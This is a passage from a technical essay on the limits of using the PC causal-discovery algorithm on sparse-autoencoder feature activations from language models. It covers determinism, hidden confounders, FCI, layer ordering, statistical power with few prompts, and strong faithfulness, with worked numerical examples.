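DGES does not solve the problem for feature tables. Its guarantee covers a variable outside a cluster only if the variable has fewer parents in the cluster than the cluster's size minus one. For the cluster {A, B}, that means no parents, so the guarantee does not cover C. Clusters are also hard to find when there are more features than samples, because a linear regression on all the other features will usually fit every feature perfectly, making every feature look deterministic. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes an older variant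 of PC that adds tests for pairs of variables that carry the same information about a third, as A and B do about C. These tests can detect the ambiguity but cannot resolve it.

Because the network is deterministic, Yin and colleagues make weaker claims. They fit linear equations to the activations and interpret the residual as linearisation error, the gap between the network's nonlinear computation and the best linear fit, rather than as independent noise. They do not rely on theorems that would guarantee the true causal graph. They call their output a dependency skeleton and use its weights only to rank dependencies.

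Linearisation error can prevent PC from deleting a true edge. Let A be a standard normal variable, let B = max(0, A), and let C be B plus independent noise with the same variance as B. A determines B, so an ideal test would delete B–C. But the Fisher z test removes only the best linear prediction from A, which leaves part of B. The partial correlation of B and C given A is 0.46, which gives a z of about 4.9 with 100 samples, so PC keeps the edge. This happens only because the test doesn't fully control for A, and the same failure can preserve false edges elsewhere.

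### Common causes outside the table

A table of a few hundred features from a transformer will not satisfy causal sufficiency. The prompt influences every feature, and the residual stream also carries forward many quantities that the table doesn't record. Yin and colleagues give SAE reconstruction error as another reason causal sufficiency fails.

Suppose an unrecorded feature L in layer 2 has a correlation of 0.7 with both feature A in layer 5 and feature B in layer 9, and A does not influence B. A and B then have a correlation of 0.49. If no other recorded feature carries information about L, no conditioning set removes this correlation, and the PC algorithm returns a false edge between A and B.

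Researchers can control for some common causes by conditioning on properties of the prompt, such as its topic or template. They cannot condition on the whole prompt, because it determines every activation and leaves nothing to test. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) grouped prompts by task, answer and length in tokens. When they pooled the groups within a task, differences between groups typically accounted for most of the measured association between features and the model's output. Günther and colleagues address a similar problem in data from several sources by adding a variable that records the source. With partial correlations, conditioning on this variable amounts to subtracting each source's mean. For prompts built from templates, researchers could subtract each feature's mean within each template, which removes average differences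 between templates. Estimating these means uses up samples, however, and Günther and colleagues still found extra false edges when samples were too few.

Reconstruction error is harder to include. *circuit-tracer*, a software package that traces influence between features through the model's own weights, represents the error with explicit nodes, much as Marks and colleagues do. In a table of recordings, the error would take 512 columns, one for each entry of h, and a hundred prompts are too few to condition on that many variables. Including all of it would also bring determinism back, because the SAE's reconstruction and the error add up to h, and the h vectors at all positions determine every later activation. Adding columns reduces the number of hidden common causes but makes deterministic relations more likely, so a larger table can satisfy one of PC's assumptions better and another worse.

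The choice of prompts can create dependence too. Suppose features A and B are independent and each makes the model more likely to refuse a request. If a researcher keeps only prompts that the model refuses, A and B can become dependent, because selecting on refusal conditions on a collider.

The fast causal inference algorithm (FCI), which Spirtes, Christopher Meek and Thomas Richardson introduced in 1995, does not assume causal sufficiency. It begins like PC and then runs further tests with additional conditioning sets, because hidden causes can leave a pair whose neighbours include no separating set. Averin and colleagues describe its output, a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which each end of an edge has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means that the tests do not determine the mark. If no selection took place, the main edges have these meanings:

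| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other, and they have a hidden common cause |
| A ○→ B | B does not influence A; A may influence B, they may have a hidden common cause, or both |
| A ○–○ B | The tests settle neither end |

For dependent features in the same layer, A ↔ B is the right answer. For features in different layers, the layer order rules out influence from the later feature B on the earlier feature A, which gives A ○→ B. FCI can only resolve the remaining circle with the help of other features. Let P be a feature in an even earlier layer that influences A and can reach B only through A. The relation between P and B then depends on how A and B are connected:

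| Connection between A and B | P and B | P and B, given A |
|---|---|---|
| A influences B | dependent | independent |
| Hidden common cause | independent | dependent |
| Both | dependent | dependent |

In the top row, FCI returns A → B. If A and B only share a hidden common cause, it returns A ↔ B. If A causes B and they also share a hidden common cause, P and B stay dependent under every conditioning set, so FCI keeps an edge between them and the circle at A remains. The same pattern appears in a transformer whenever P affects B through the residual stream without passing through A, so researchers should expect many circles.

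FCI also needs more tests than PC, often with larger conditioning sets, and these tests have less power when samples are few. It does not help with determinism either, because it assumes faithfulness just as PC does.

### What the layer order can fix

Giving PC the layer order as background knowledge greatly reduces the number of possible graphs. With 1,000 features spread evenly over ten layers, 49,500 of the 499,500 pairs lie within a layer. If the graph represents influence in the forward pass, the researcher can rule out edges between these pairs. An edge between any of the remaining 450,000 pairs can point in only one direction, so PC outputs a single DAG instead of an equivalence class.

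The order also reduces the number of conditioning sets. Under PC's assumptions, if an earlier feature X does not directly influence a later feature Y, then conditioning on Y's parents, which are all in earlier layers than Y, makes X and Y independent. PC can therefore leave every feature in Y's layer or later out of the conditioning set. For a pair in layers 1 and 2, this leaves 99 candidates instead of 998. It also prevents PC from conditioning on a feature that X and Y both influence.

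Arrowheads also become more reliable because they no longer depend on which separating sets PC happened to store. A wrong test can still add or remove an edge, but it cannot reverse the arrows around that edge.

Yin and colleagues impose the same order on their regression by fixing all coefficients from later to earlier steps at zero, and they place attention before the MLP within each layer. They say that taking the order from the architecture also avoids a problem with methods that learn it from data. In simulated benchmarks, variables later in the causal order often have larger variances, so such a method can seem to discover the order when it is only sorting by variance.

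Token positions provide a finer order, because a feature at position 10 cannot influence a later layer at position 5. This information is lost when each row of the table contains only an average or sum over positions. A dependence between the averages of A and B may then come from prompts in which B activates early and A only later, even though A could not have influenced B in those prompts.

Prompt properties come before every layer. If a researcher randomly varies one word across the prompts and records it as W, no feature can influence W, and W shares no common cause with any feature. Günther and colleagues explain how such outside variables help to direct edges. If W → X — Y and there is no edge between W and Y, PC's collider check and Rule 1 determine the direction of X — Y. Software that ignores the layer order could use this method to direct edges, and a direction that contradicts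 the layer order would reveal a test error or a violated assumption.

Knowing the layer order does not show that one feature influences another. In the example with the hidden feature L, PC returns the false edge A — B, and the layer order turns it into A → B. The arrow looks like a stronger claim than the undirected edge, but the data contain no more evidence for it. The order only establishes that if either feature influences the other, A influences B. It also cannot restore an edge that PC deleted because of a deterministic relation.

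### From dependence to influence

Even an accurately measured dependence may leave the effect of an intervention open. Guo and colleagues prove this for a model output F that depends smoothly on the activations h. Suppose the recorded activations vary only in some directions. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to all of these directions, and a recorded activation x₁, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

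F_ζ equals F on every recorded prompt, so any statistic calculated from the recordings is the same for both. But F and F_ζ can respond differently to an intervention that moves the activations in a direction the recordings do not cover. By choosing ζ, we can make this difference as large as we like, positive or negative. Unless further assumptions rule out functions like F_ζ, we cannot determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect from the recordings.

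This situation is likely when samples are few, because n prompts cover at most n − 1 directions. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven prompts and found that nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the recorded directions. They studied effects on the model's output, but the same construction works if F is the value of a later feature before σ is applied.

They also measured the gap in four combinations of model and SAE, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They regressed the model's output on each feature's recorded activation and compared the slope with the average effect of a small change in the feature, calculated from the network's gradients. The median ratio of the slope to the gradient-based effect ranged from tens to hundreds. When setting a feature to zero changed the output, the regression predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17–35% of cases, compared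 with 91–97% for the gradients. One likely reason is that the regression used only the final token position, so it predicted no change for a feature that activates elsewhere.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting a statistical method's top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed this probability, while setting its 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

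A PC edge also differs in scope from an edge found by tracing the network directly. Each edge in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes computation on a single prompt, traced through a replacement model that has more interpretable components in place of the MLPs. The edge's relevance to the original network depends on how well the two models match. PC returns one graph for a whole set of prompts. Feature A may influence feature B on only some of those prompts, or raise B on some and lower it on others, and a single edge cannot represent this variation.

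These gaps are another reason to use PC's output only as a shortlist for interventions. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, which proposes learning graphs over attention heads and MLP layers, recommends the same use and warns that causal sufficiency and faithfulness may not hold in neural networks. Its PC script is not yet implemented.

Claims about the outside world need a different kind of evidence. Prompts are a sample of text, and people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. If a researcher wrote the prompts, the dependence between the rain and umbrella features may only reflect which sentences the researcher chose to write. Intervening on the network does not provide the missing evidence. If setting the rain feature to a high value activates the umbrella feature, the model uses the rain feature to compute the umbrella feature, but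 it could have learned to do so from any regular association in its training text, including a false belief that many people repeat.

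## What a test can detect with few samples

Even if a network satisfied all of PC's other assumptions, many test decisions would be wrong when samples are few. The formula behind the Fisher z test gives the strength a dependence must have before PC is likely to detect it, so a researcher can work out which edges PC could find with a planned prompt set before recording activations.

### Why samples are scarce

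A language model can process thousands of prompts in minutes, but prompts that show the behaviour under study are much harder to get than ordinary text, which is practically unlimited. Someone has to write or select them and often label them, for example by judging whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake. Even standard test sets can be small. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew several samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and left out three datasets from an earlier study because they had relatively few prompts.

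Samples are harder to collect when the behaviour is rare. If a model shows a behaviour on one prompt in 500, collecting 100 examples means running about 50,000 prompts and checking every output. Some behaviours only appear over a long transcript, such as an agent's attempt at a programming task. Each run may then produce tens of thousands of tokens but only one sample.

A researcher can go from 4,096 feature columns to 32,768 by downloading a larger SAE dictionary, but each additional row requires another suitable prompt.

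### What counts as a sample

Giving each token its own row makes the table longer without adding as much information as the row count suggests. We can estimate the difference. Suppose the table has N rows in groups of m, where a group is one prompt, and that features A and B are independent of each other. Let g_A be the correlation between A's values in two rows of the same group, and g_B the same for B. The sample correlation between A and B then varies about as much as it would in a table with

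n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) g_A g_B)

independent rows. If both features are constant within each prompt, g_A and g_B are 1 and n_eff is simply the number of prompts.

With 50 prompts of 100 tokens each and g_A = g_B = 0.5, the table has 5,000 rows, but n_eff is only 194. A Fisher z test with n = 5,000 and a significance level of 0.01 will reject independence for about 61% of independent pairs instead of 1%. Counting each prompt as one sample avoids this error. It wastes some information in this example, but no single value of n_eff is right for the whole table, because g_A and g_B differ from feature to feature.

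Prompts built from a template raise the same problem. If a script fills 10 templates with 30 sets of words each, and the template accounts for 80% of each feature's variance, the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. Subtracting each feature's mean within each template recovers most of the loss, since it uses only nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of templates. The graph then describes only how features vary together within a template.

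It may also not carry over to other templates. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that test subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found a circuit for each one, meaning the part of the network's computational graph that best reproduces the model's behaviour. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. More prompts from the first group would therefore reveal little about how the model handles the second, so the number of templates matters more than the number of prompts for a claim about the whole task.

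Wu and colleagues chose circuit edges by approximating the effects of interventions, so methods other than independence tests can also give unstable results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that even exactly computed causal effects vary a great deal from one input to the next. Circuits found by averaging these effects over a dataset still changed a lot when the inputs changed slightly. They recommend routinely reporting how stable a circuit is, which would be equally useful for a graph learned with PC.

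### When features outnumber samples

The sample covariance matrix has one row and one column for each feature. Each prompt contributes one vector of deviations from the average activations. These vectors add up to zero, so n prompts span at most n − 1 independent directions. With 200 prompts and 1,000 features, at least 801 independent directions have a sample variance of exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse.

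This rules out partial correlations given all other features. To calculate them, we invert the covariance matrix and read off the entries of the inverse, K:

ρ_XY·rest = −K_XY / √(K_XX K_YY)

These numbers are undefined without an inverse. The sample contains no information about how X and Y vary when the other 998 features stay fixed, because no linear combination of the 200 prompts changes X or Y while keeping all those features fixed.

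PC avoids the problem because its conditioning sets are small. A test that conditions on three features needs only a five-by-five block of the covariance matrix.

Each feature in the conditioning set still uses up one degree of freedom. To remove a feature's linear influence from X and Y, we estimate a coefficient for it, which takes one dimension away from the residuals. The Fisher z test accounts for this with the factor √(n − |S| − 3). When |S| reaches n − 3, the factor is zero, so z is zero whatever the data are, and PC would delete the edge. For larger sets, the number under the root is negative. The test is already almost useless when |S| is slightly below n − 3. With 30 samples and 26 features in the set, PC keeps an edge only if the partial correlation exceeds 0.99.

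PC tests with large conditioning sets when a feature keeps many neighbours. *The Reduced PC-Algorithm* (2018) points out that in many kinds of random network the largest number of neighbours grows with the size of the network, which makes PC slower and less accurate. A researcher can limit the size of the conditioning sets. According to Averin and colleagues, three of the six libraries they compared support this for PC: pgmpy, bnlearn and pcalg. A limit prevents the weakest tests from deleting true edges, but it also leaves any false edge that only a larger set would have removed.

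### The smallest detectable dependence

PC keeps an edge when z is beyond the critical value c, which is 2.58 at a level of 0.01. Solving for the correlation gives the rejection threshold:

r_min = tanh(c / √(n − |S| − 3))

With three features in the conditioning set, the smallest partial correlation the test can detect, r_min, is 0.37 for 50 samples and 0.15 for 300.

A true partial correlation equal to the threshold is not enough for reliable detection, because the sample value falls below the true one about half the time. For Gaussian data, z is approximately normal with variance 1 and mean √(n − |S| − 3) · arctanh(ρ), where ρ is the true partial correlation. For a power of 80%, this mean has to exceed c by 0.84:

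ρ₈₀ = tanh((c + 0.84) / √(n − |S| − 3))

With 50 samples and three features in the set, this gives 0.47. The table lists the rejection threshold first and the correlation that PC detects with 80% power second, both at a level of 0.01:

| Samples | No conditioning | 3 features in the set | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
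| 50 | 0.36 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.29 / 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.11 |

These values are for independent samples, so a researcher whose prompts include near-copies should use the effective number of samples. They also assume Gaussian activations, but features that are zero on most prompts do not have a Gaussian distribution.

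Turning the formula round gives the number of samples needed to detect a given partial correlation with 80% power:

n = |S| + 3 + ((c + 0.84) / arctanh(ρ))²

When conditioning on three features, detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 requires 45 samples, 0.3 requires 128, 0.2 requires 291 and 0.1 requires about 1,170. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Relaxing the significance level from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the detectable correlation at n = 50 only from 0.47 to 0.40, and it makes false positives five times as common among independent pairs.

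Averin and colleagues write that power falls sharply as the conditioning set grows. This is usually because the partial correlation shrinks. Lost degrees of freedom explain the drop only when samples are very few. With 300 samples, conditioning on 20 features barely changes the threshold. If the features in S explain 90% of the variance of X, the test can use only the remaining 10% to detect a relation between X and Y, and for a weak relation it needs about ten times as many samples. The near-copies from the earlier chain A → B → C, where A and B had a correlation of 0.99, are an extreme case. With about 1,000 prompts, the expected z for the edge between B and C reaches the threshold of 2.58, but PC would still miss the edge half the time. Reaching 80% power takes nearly 1,800 prompts.

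Features with many causes are also hard to connect to those causes. If a feature's causes are independent of one another, its squared correlations with them cannot add up to more than 1. A feature that depends equally on 25 independent earlier features therefore has a correlation of at most 0.2 with each. With 50 samples, PC detects a correlation of 0.2 about 12% of the time, so in round 0 it keeps about three of the 25 edges and deletes the rest. Conditioning on the other causes would make each influence much easier to detect, because it would remove their contribution to the variance, but PC deletes most of the edges before it conditions on anything.

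The surviving edges will also look stronger than they are. At n = 50, a sample correlation must exceed 0.36 to survive round 0, so every edge that PC keeps in this example appears to have nearly twice its true strength or more. A researcher who ranks edges by sample correlation can expect the values to drop on new prompts.

### One chain at three sample sizes

In the earlier chain X → Z → Y, the correlations are 0.6 between X and Z, 0.5 between Z and Y, and 0.30 between X and Y. With 100 samples, PC found the correct answer, X — Z — Y. The next table also shows z for smaller samples, again with sample correlations equal to the true ones. PC deletes an edge if z is below 2.58.

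| Pair | Given | Correlation | z, n = 30 | z, n = 50 | z, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | nothing | 0.30 | 1.61 | 2.12 | 3.05 |
| X, Z | nothing | 0.60 | 3.60 | 4.75 | 6.83 |
| Z, Y | nothing | 0.50 | 2.85 | 3.77 | 5.41 |
| X, Z | Y | 0.54 | 3.11 | 4.14 | 5.98 |
| Z, Y | X | 0.42 | 2.28 | 3.03 | 4.38 |
| **Output** | | | X — Z, with Y alone | X → Z ← Y | X — Z — Y |

With 30 samples, PC deletes the X–Y edge in round 0 and then loses the true edge between Z and Y in round 1.

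With 50 samples, PC finds the right skeleton but the wrong arrows. It should delete the X–Y edge, because X influences Y only through Z. But it deletes the edge in round 0, because the correlation of 0.30 is too weak to detect, and stores the empty set as the separating set, so it never tests whether X and Y are independent given Z. Since Z is not in the stored set, PC treats Z as a collider and draws X → Z ← Y. This graph wrongly implies that Y influences Z and that X has no effect on Y.

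At a level of 0.01, PC draws the same false collider at every sample size from 38 to 72. At 0.05 the range is 24 to 43, so with 30 samples the less strict level replaces a missing edge with a false collider. In real data the correlations vary from dataset to dataset, so even with 100 prompts, PC at a level of 0.01 would miss the X–Y correlation about a third of the time, and it would then usually draw the false collider. Reducing the chance of missing the correlation to 1% takes about 250 samples.

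Weaker links widen the range of sample sizes in which a false collider is the most likely result. If both links in a chain have a correlation of r, the two ends have a correlation of only r². For r = 0.2, PC needs about 290 samples to detect a single link with 80% power, but about 7,300 to detect the correlation of 0.04 between the ends. The range then runs from roughly 300 to 4,000 samples, so collecting more prompts can make the arrows less accurate at first.

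*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of this kind to show that some of PC's errors can't be detected from its output and the tests it ran. Each variable in the chain is 0.2 times the previous one plus noise of variance 1. With 1,000 samples, z is above 6 for both links but only about 1.2 for the two ends. PC then returns the false collider, which fits all the test results because the ends look independent and both links look dependent.

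Testing the two ends of the chain given the middle variable would reveal the false collider. The test would again detect no dependence, whereas a collider would make the ends dependent given the middle variable. Conservative PC runs this test. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012) proposed the algorithm in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* because PC draws a false collider, even with unlimited data, if the two ends of a chain are independent both with and without conditioning on the middle variable. In the 50-sample chain, both the empty set and {Z} appear to separate X and Y, so conservative PC leaves the triple undecided.

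In simulations on random linear Gaussian models with 5 to 100 variables and 1,000 samples each, conservative PC drew far fewer false arrowheads than PC, missed about as many true ones, and took only slightly longer. It left about 30% of the unshielded triples undecided in sparser graphs and 40% in denser ones. Since PC drew too many false arrowheads even with at least ten samples per variable, the conservative version is a sensible default for a feature table with fewer than one sample per feature.

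For features in different layers, the layer order also prevents this error. If X, Z and Y are in layers 3, 5 and 9, an arrow from Y to Z is impossible, and at n = 50 PC returns the correct graph X → Z → Y. At n = 30 the order does not help, because PC still deletes the edge between Z and Y.

Low power therefore tends to produce a sparse, readable graph whose arrows look definite. PC would return a sparse graph even if the influences were dense and individually weak, so a researcher may mistake the sparsity for a finding about the network. According to *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018), PC generally tends to miss edges, often finding only a fraction of the true ones. The paper attributes the losses to the number of tests each edge has to pass, because PC never restores a deleted edge. If an edge faced ten independent tests with a power of 80% each, it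 would survive all of them only 11% of the time. PC's tests overlap, so the real survival rate is higher, but it is still below 80%.

Running PC on a quarter, half and then all of the prompts can show whether the sample size limits the graph. If the number of edges keeps rising, more prompts would probably add more. Faltenbacher and colleagues suggest a similar check using a coherency score, the share of PC's test results that agree with the graph it returns. A score that rises with the sample size indicates errors from small samples, while one that stays low indicates a violated assumption, such as a hidden common cause. A high score is weaker evidence, since it averaged 1.0 in their simulations of the weak chain with 1,000 samples.

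No formula gives PC's power to recover a whole graph. Averin and colleagues list this as a gap in current theory, because PC's tests depend on one another and the algorithm reuses their results to draw arrows. Researchers can estimate the power by simulation. They generate random graphs with as many nodes as the feature table has columns, draw as many samples as they have independent prompts, and count how many of the known edges and arrows PC recovers. The estimate depends on the edge strengths they choose, so they should include weak ones.

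## When a whole graph can be trusted with more features than samples

A table of 200 features contains 19,900 pairs. If all the features were independent, the Fisher z test at a level of 0.01 would still give a false positive for about 199 pairs, and PC would keep those edges after round 0. With 1,000 features, it would keep about 5,000. The significance level limits the error rate of each test, but the number of errors in the graph grows with the number of tests. Yu and colleagues list this multiple testing problem among the main challenges for constraint-based methods. Colombo and Maathuis (2014) describe PC as computationally feasible for sparse graphs with up to thousands of variables, so researchers can rarely tell from a long running time that they have too few samples.

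### How later rounds remove chance edges

PC tests the surviving edges again in later rounds and removes some that arose by chance. Suppose X and Y are unrelated but have a sample correlation of 0.27 over 100 prompts, just above the round 0 threshold of 0.26. Another unrelated feature Z has a sample correlation of 0.28 with X and 0.10 with Y. The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is then 0.253, which is below the round 1 threshold of 0.257, so PC deletes the edge. If the correlation between Z and Y had been −0.10, the partial correlation would have been 0.31 and PC would have kept the edge in that round.

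An edge must pass every test to stay in the graph, and each chance neighbour adds more tests, so pruning is strongest when round 0 leaves many chance edges. Kalisch and Bühlmann simulated graphs with 2,187 variables and 300 samples at a significance level of 0.05. At that level, round 0 would leave at least 119,000 false edges, but the finished graphs had about 2,900.

The same tests also deleted about a fifth of the true edges. The simulation had six settings, in which the average number of neighbours rose from 1.4 to 3.5. The last column below follows from these averages and the two error rates:

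| Variables | Samples | True edges found | Unconnected pairs that got an edge | Share of returned edges that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 61% | 2.3% | 15% |
| 27 | 100 | 70% | 1.1% | 16% |
| 81 | 150 | 75% | 0.65% | 22% |
| 243 | 200 | 77% | 0.40% | 31% |
| 729 | 250 | 79% | 0.22% | 39% |
| 2,187 | 300 | 81% | 0.12% | 48% |

Kalisch and Bühlmann point out that both error rates improve from row to row, as their theory predicts. The graph nevertheless becomes less reliable, with nearly half its edges false in the largest setting. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, while the number of true edges grows only a little faster than the number of variables, so even a tiny error rate per pair produces about as many false edges as true ones.

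The significance level controls how sparse the graph is, but it does not correspond to any error rate of the finished graph, because PC chooses each test based on earlier results. Kalisch and Bühlmann compared eight levels between 0.00005 and 0.1, and counted how many edges they had to add, remove or reverse to turn PC's output into the correct CPDAG. The average count was lowest at 0.005 and 0.01, and rose more steeply above these levels than below. But these simulations had at most 100 variables, and more than 90% of the settings had at least as many samples as variables. A table with thousands of features probably needs a stricter level.

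### Why there may be more features than samples

The number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the number of features. To keep the chance of any false edge in round 0 below 1%, we can test each pair at a level of 0.01 divided by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction). The next table shows how many samples we then need to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power. Without the correction, we need about 125.

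| Features | Pairs | Critical value | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19,900 | 5.03 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.61 | 440 |
| 32,768 | 537 million | 6.72 | 600 |

Going from 200 features to 32,768 takes only two-thirds more samples. The chance that an unrelated pair's test statistic exceeds a critical value c falls roughly as exp(−c²/2), so c needs to grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

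Kalisch and Bühlmann extend this argument to all of PC's rounds. If the largest conditioning set has m features, the number of possible tests is at most of order p^(m+2). In a preprint of their paper, they bound the probability of any error by this number times the highest error probability of a single test. The number of tests grows as a power of p, while the highest error probability falls exponentially with n. Having more features than samples does not make the individual tests worse, because each test uses only |S| + 2 columns.

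Their theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger tables in which the graph may grow along with n. PC recovers the correct skeleton and CPDAG with a probability that tends to 1, provided that the significance level shrinks at a suitable rate and the following conditions hold:

- The rows are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution that is faithful to a DAG.
- p grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The power can be as large as we like.
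- The largest number of neighbours, q, grows no faster than n^(1−b), for some b between 0 and 1 (b may equal 1 but not 0).
- Every non-zero partial correlation has an absolute value of at least cₙ, which may shrink, but no faster than n^(−d) for some d between 0 and b/2.
- No partial correlation exceeds a fixed limit below 1.

The probability of an error is then of order exp(−Cn^(1−2d)), where C is an unknown constant, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether 200 prompts are enough for a particular table. Kalisch and Bühlmann say their proof also yields explicit error bounds, but that these are loose.

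The theorem also does not supply a usable significance level, because the level in its proof depends on cₙ, which we do not know in practice. That level puts the critical value at √n · cₙ/2, about halfway between zero and the z that the weakest true dependence would produce. Suppose we knew that the weakest partial correlation was 0.3. With 100 samples, the critical value would be 1.5, which corresponds to a level of 0.13, and about 2,700 of 19,900 unrelated pairs would pass round 0. With 1,000 samples, the critical value would be 4.7. We would then expect 0.04 false edges in round 0, and a correlation of 0.3 would typically give a z of 9.8. False edges and missed edges would therefore both be rare at 1,000 samples, but no critical value avoids both at 100.

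Few of these conditions are plausible for features. The limit on p is not a problem, since even 32,768 is less than 200². But activations that are mostly zero are not Gaussian. We also have no general reason to expect few neighbours, because a feature can depend on anything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Having many neighbours makes the lower bound on partial correlations harder to satisfy, because a feature with many independent causes can correlate only weakly with most of them. Near-copies of a feature in neighbouring layers, with correlations of 0.99 or more, make the upper bound hard to satisfy.

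*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) gives the required lower bound as √(q · ln p / n), up to a constant factor. With 1,000 features and at most five neighbours each, this is about 0.42 for 200 prompts and 0.06 for 10,000. The constant is unknown, so these values only indicate a scale. Still, they suggest that a few hundred prompts can support a whole graph only if it is very sparse and all its influences are strong.

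### When two routes nearly cancel

Requiring every non-zero partial correlation to exceed a threshold is a much stronger assumption than faithfulness, which excludes only exact cancellation. Exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the influences come from a continuous distribution. But a finite sample cannot distinguish a correlation of zero from one very close to zero. Uhler and colleagues cite an earlier proof that PC is pointwise but not uniformly consistent under faithfulness. This means that the errors disappear as n grows for any one network, but no single sample size is large enough for all networks.

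A distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a DAG if the partial correlation of X and Y given S exceeds λ in absolute value whenever S does not d-separate X and Y. Suppose that features A, B and C, in layers 3, 5 and 9, follow

B = 0.8A + U_B,  C = 0.8B − 0.5A + U_C

where A and the noise terms have variance 1. A raises C by 0.64 through B and lowers it by 0.5 directly, so the total effect is only 0.14 and the correlation of A and C is 0.11. Given B, their partial correlation is −0.36. With 100 samples and a level of 0.01, a test given B would typically detect the direct influence, with a z of −3.7. But PC first tests A and C without conditioning, gets a z of about 1.1 and deletes the edge. It then draws A → B ← C, because B is not in the separating set. The layer order corrects the arrow between B and C but does not restore the missing edge. To detect the correlation of 0.11 with 80% power, PC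 would need nearly 1,000 prompts.

Uhler and colleagues asked how often such near-cancellations occur in linear Gaussian models with noise of variance 1. For a given graph, they let every edge weight vary between −1 and 1 and measured the share of this space of weights that violates strong faithfulness. For three connected variables, six correlations have to exceed λ. If λ is 0.07, roughly 1/√200, the condition on the correlation of A and B alone rules out 7% of the space, and the other five rule out more. Ten variables have 45 pairs with 256 conditioning sets each, which gives up to 11,520 conditions.

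The share of distributions that violate strong faithfulness grows with the number of variables and the density of the graph. Uhler and colleagues call it surprisingly large even for ten variables with two neighbours on average and a λ of 0.01, and they conclude that PC has fundamental limitations. If λ is about 1/√n, 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples, far more than most feature studies have. PC also works under a weaker condition that covers only true edges and unshielded triples, with conditioning sets no larger than the largest number of neighbours any variable has. But Uhler and colleagues show that PC essentially needs this weaker condition, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

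*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) studies a different weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness. It allows very weak edges, but among three connected variables it requires any dependence to be at least a fixed fraction of the direct influence. Near-cancellation, as between A and C, remains a problem.

*Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) explains that the violating share is also the probability that strong faithfulness fails when we draw the weights at random from the chosen distribution. Training does not draw weights uniformly, so the share for a real network could be higher or lower. For example, a later layer may learn to subtract what an earlier layer wrote. Kalisch and Bühlmann's simulations used only positive weights, between 0.1 and 1. This made the graphs easier for PC, because two directed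 routes between the same variables always reinforced each other.

In a more recent simulation with weights of both signs, *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao, 2025) tested PC on random graphs with 5 or 10 variables and at most two or three parents per variable, with 100 trials. The data were generated as in the paper's main experiments, which used 200 to 1,000 samples. Each run was scored on whether PC found the right equivalence class and, separately, the right skeleton. The paper reports that PC did poorly with more variables, even on the skeleton, and did worse than the paper's own two algorithms. It attributes this to cancellations, which become more likely as variables are added.

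Part of the decline may come from counting a run as a success only when the whole graph is correct. If PC decided each pair correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 10 pairs of a five-variable graph right in 60% of runs, but all 45 pairs of a ten-variable graph in only 10%. The success rate therefore falls quickly as variables are added, even if edges are no less reliable on average.

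We can use the layer order to avoid the problem of near-cancellation. Uhler and colleagues note that if the order of the variables is known, we can test each pair given all other variables that precede the later one. In the example, this means testing A and C given B, which finds the direct influence. With few prompts, we cannot condition on hundreds of earlier features, but we can use sparse regression instead, as in Yin and colleagues' method. Daskalakis and colleagues also use regression to search for parents once they have an order, and they prove that the number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Their proof assumes linear Gaussian data with equal noise variance in every variable, a minimum edge strength and few parents. It does not require faithfulness, but its assumptions are no more plausible for features than those of PC.

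### Yeast genes as a test case

The best-known experimental check of PC with far more variables than samples comes from genetics. In *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, Maathuis, Colombo, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2010) made predictions from the yeast dataset described earlier, with 5,361 genes and 63 samples, and compared them with measurements from 234 strains that each lacked one gene.

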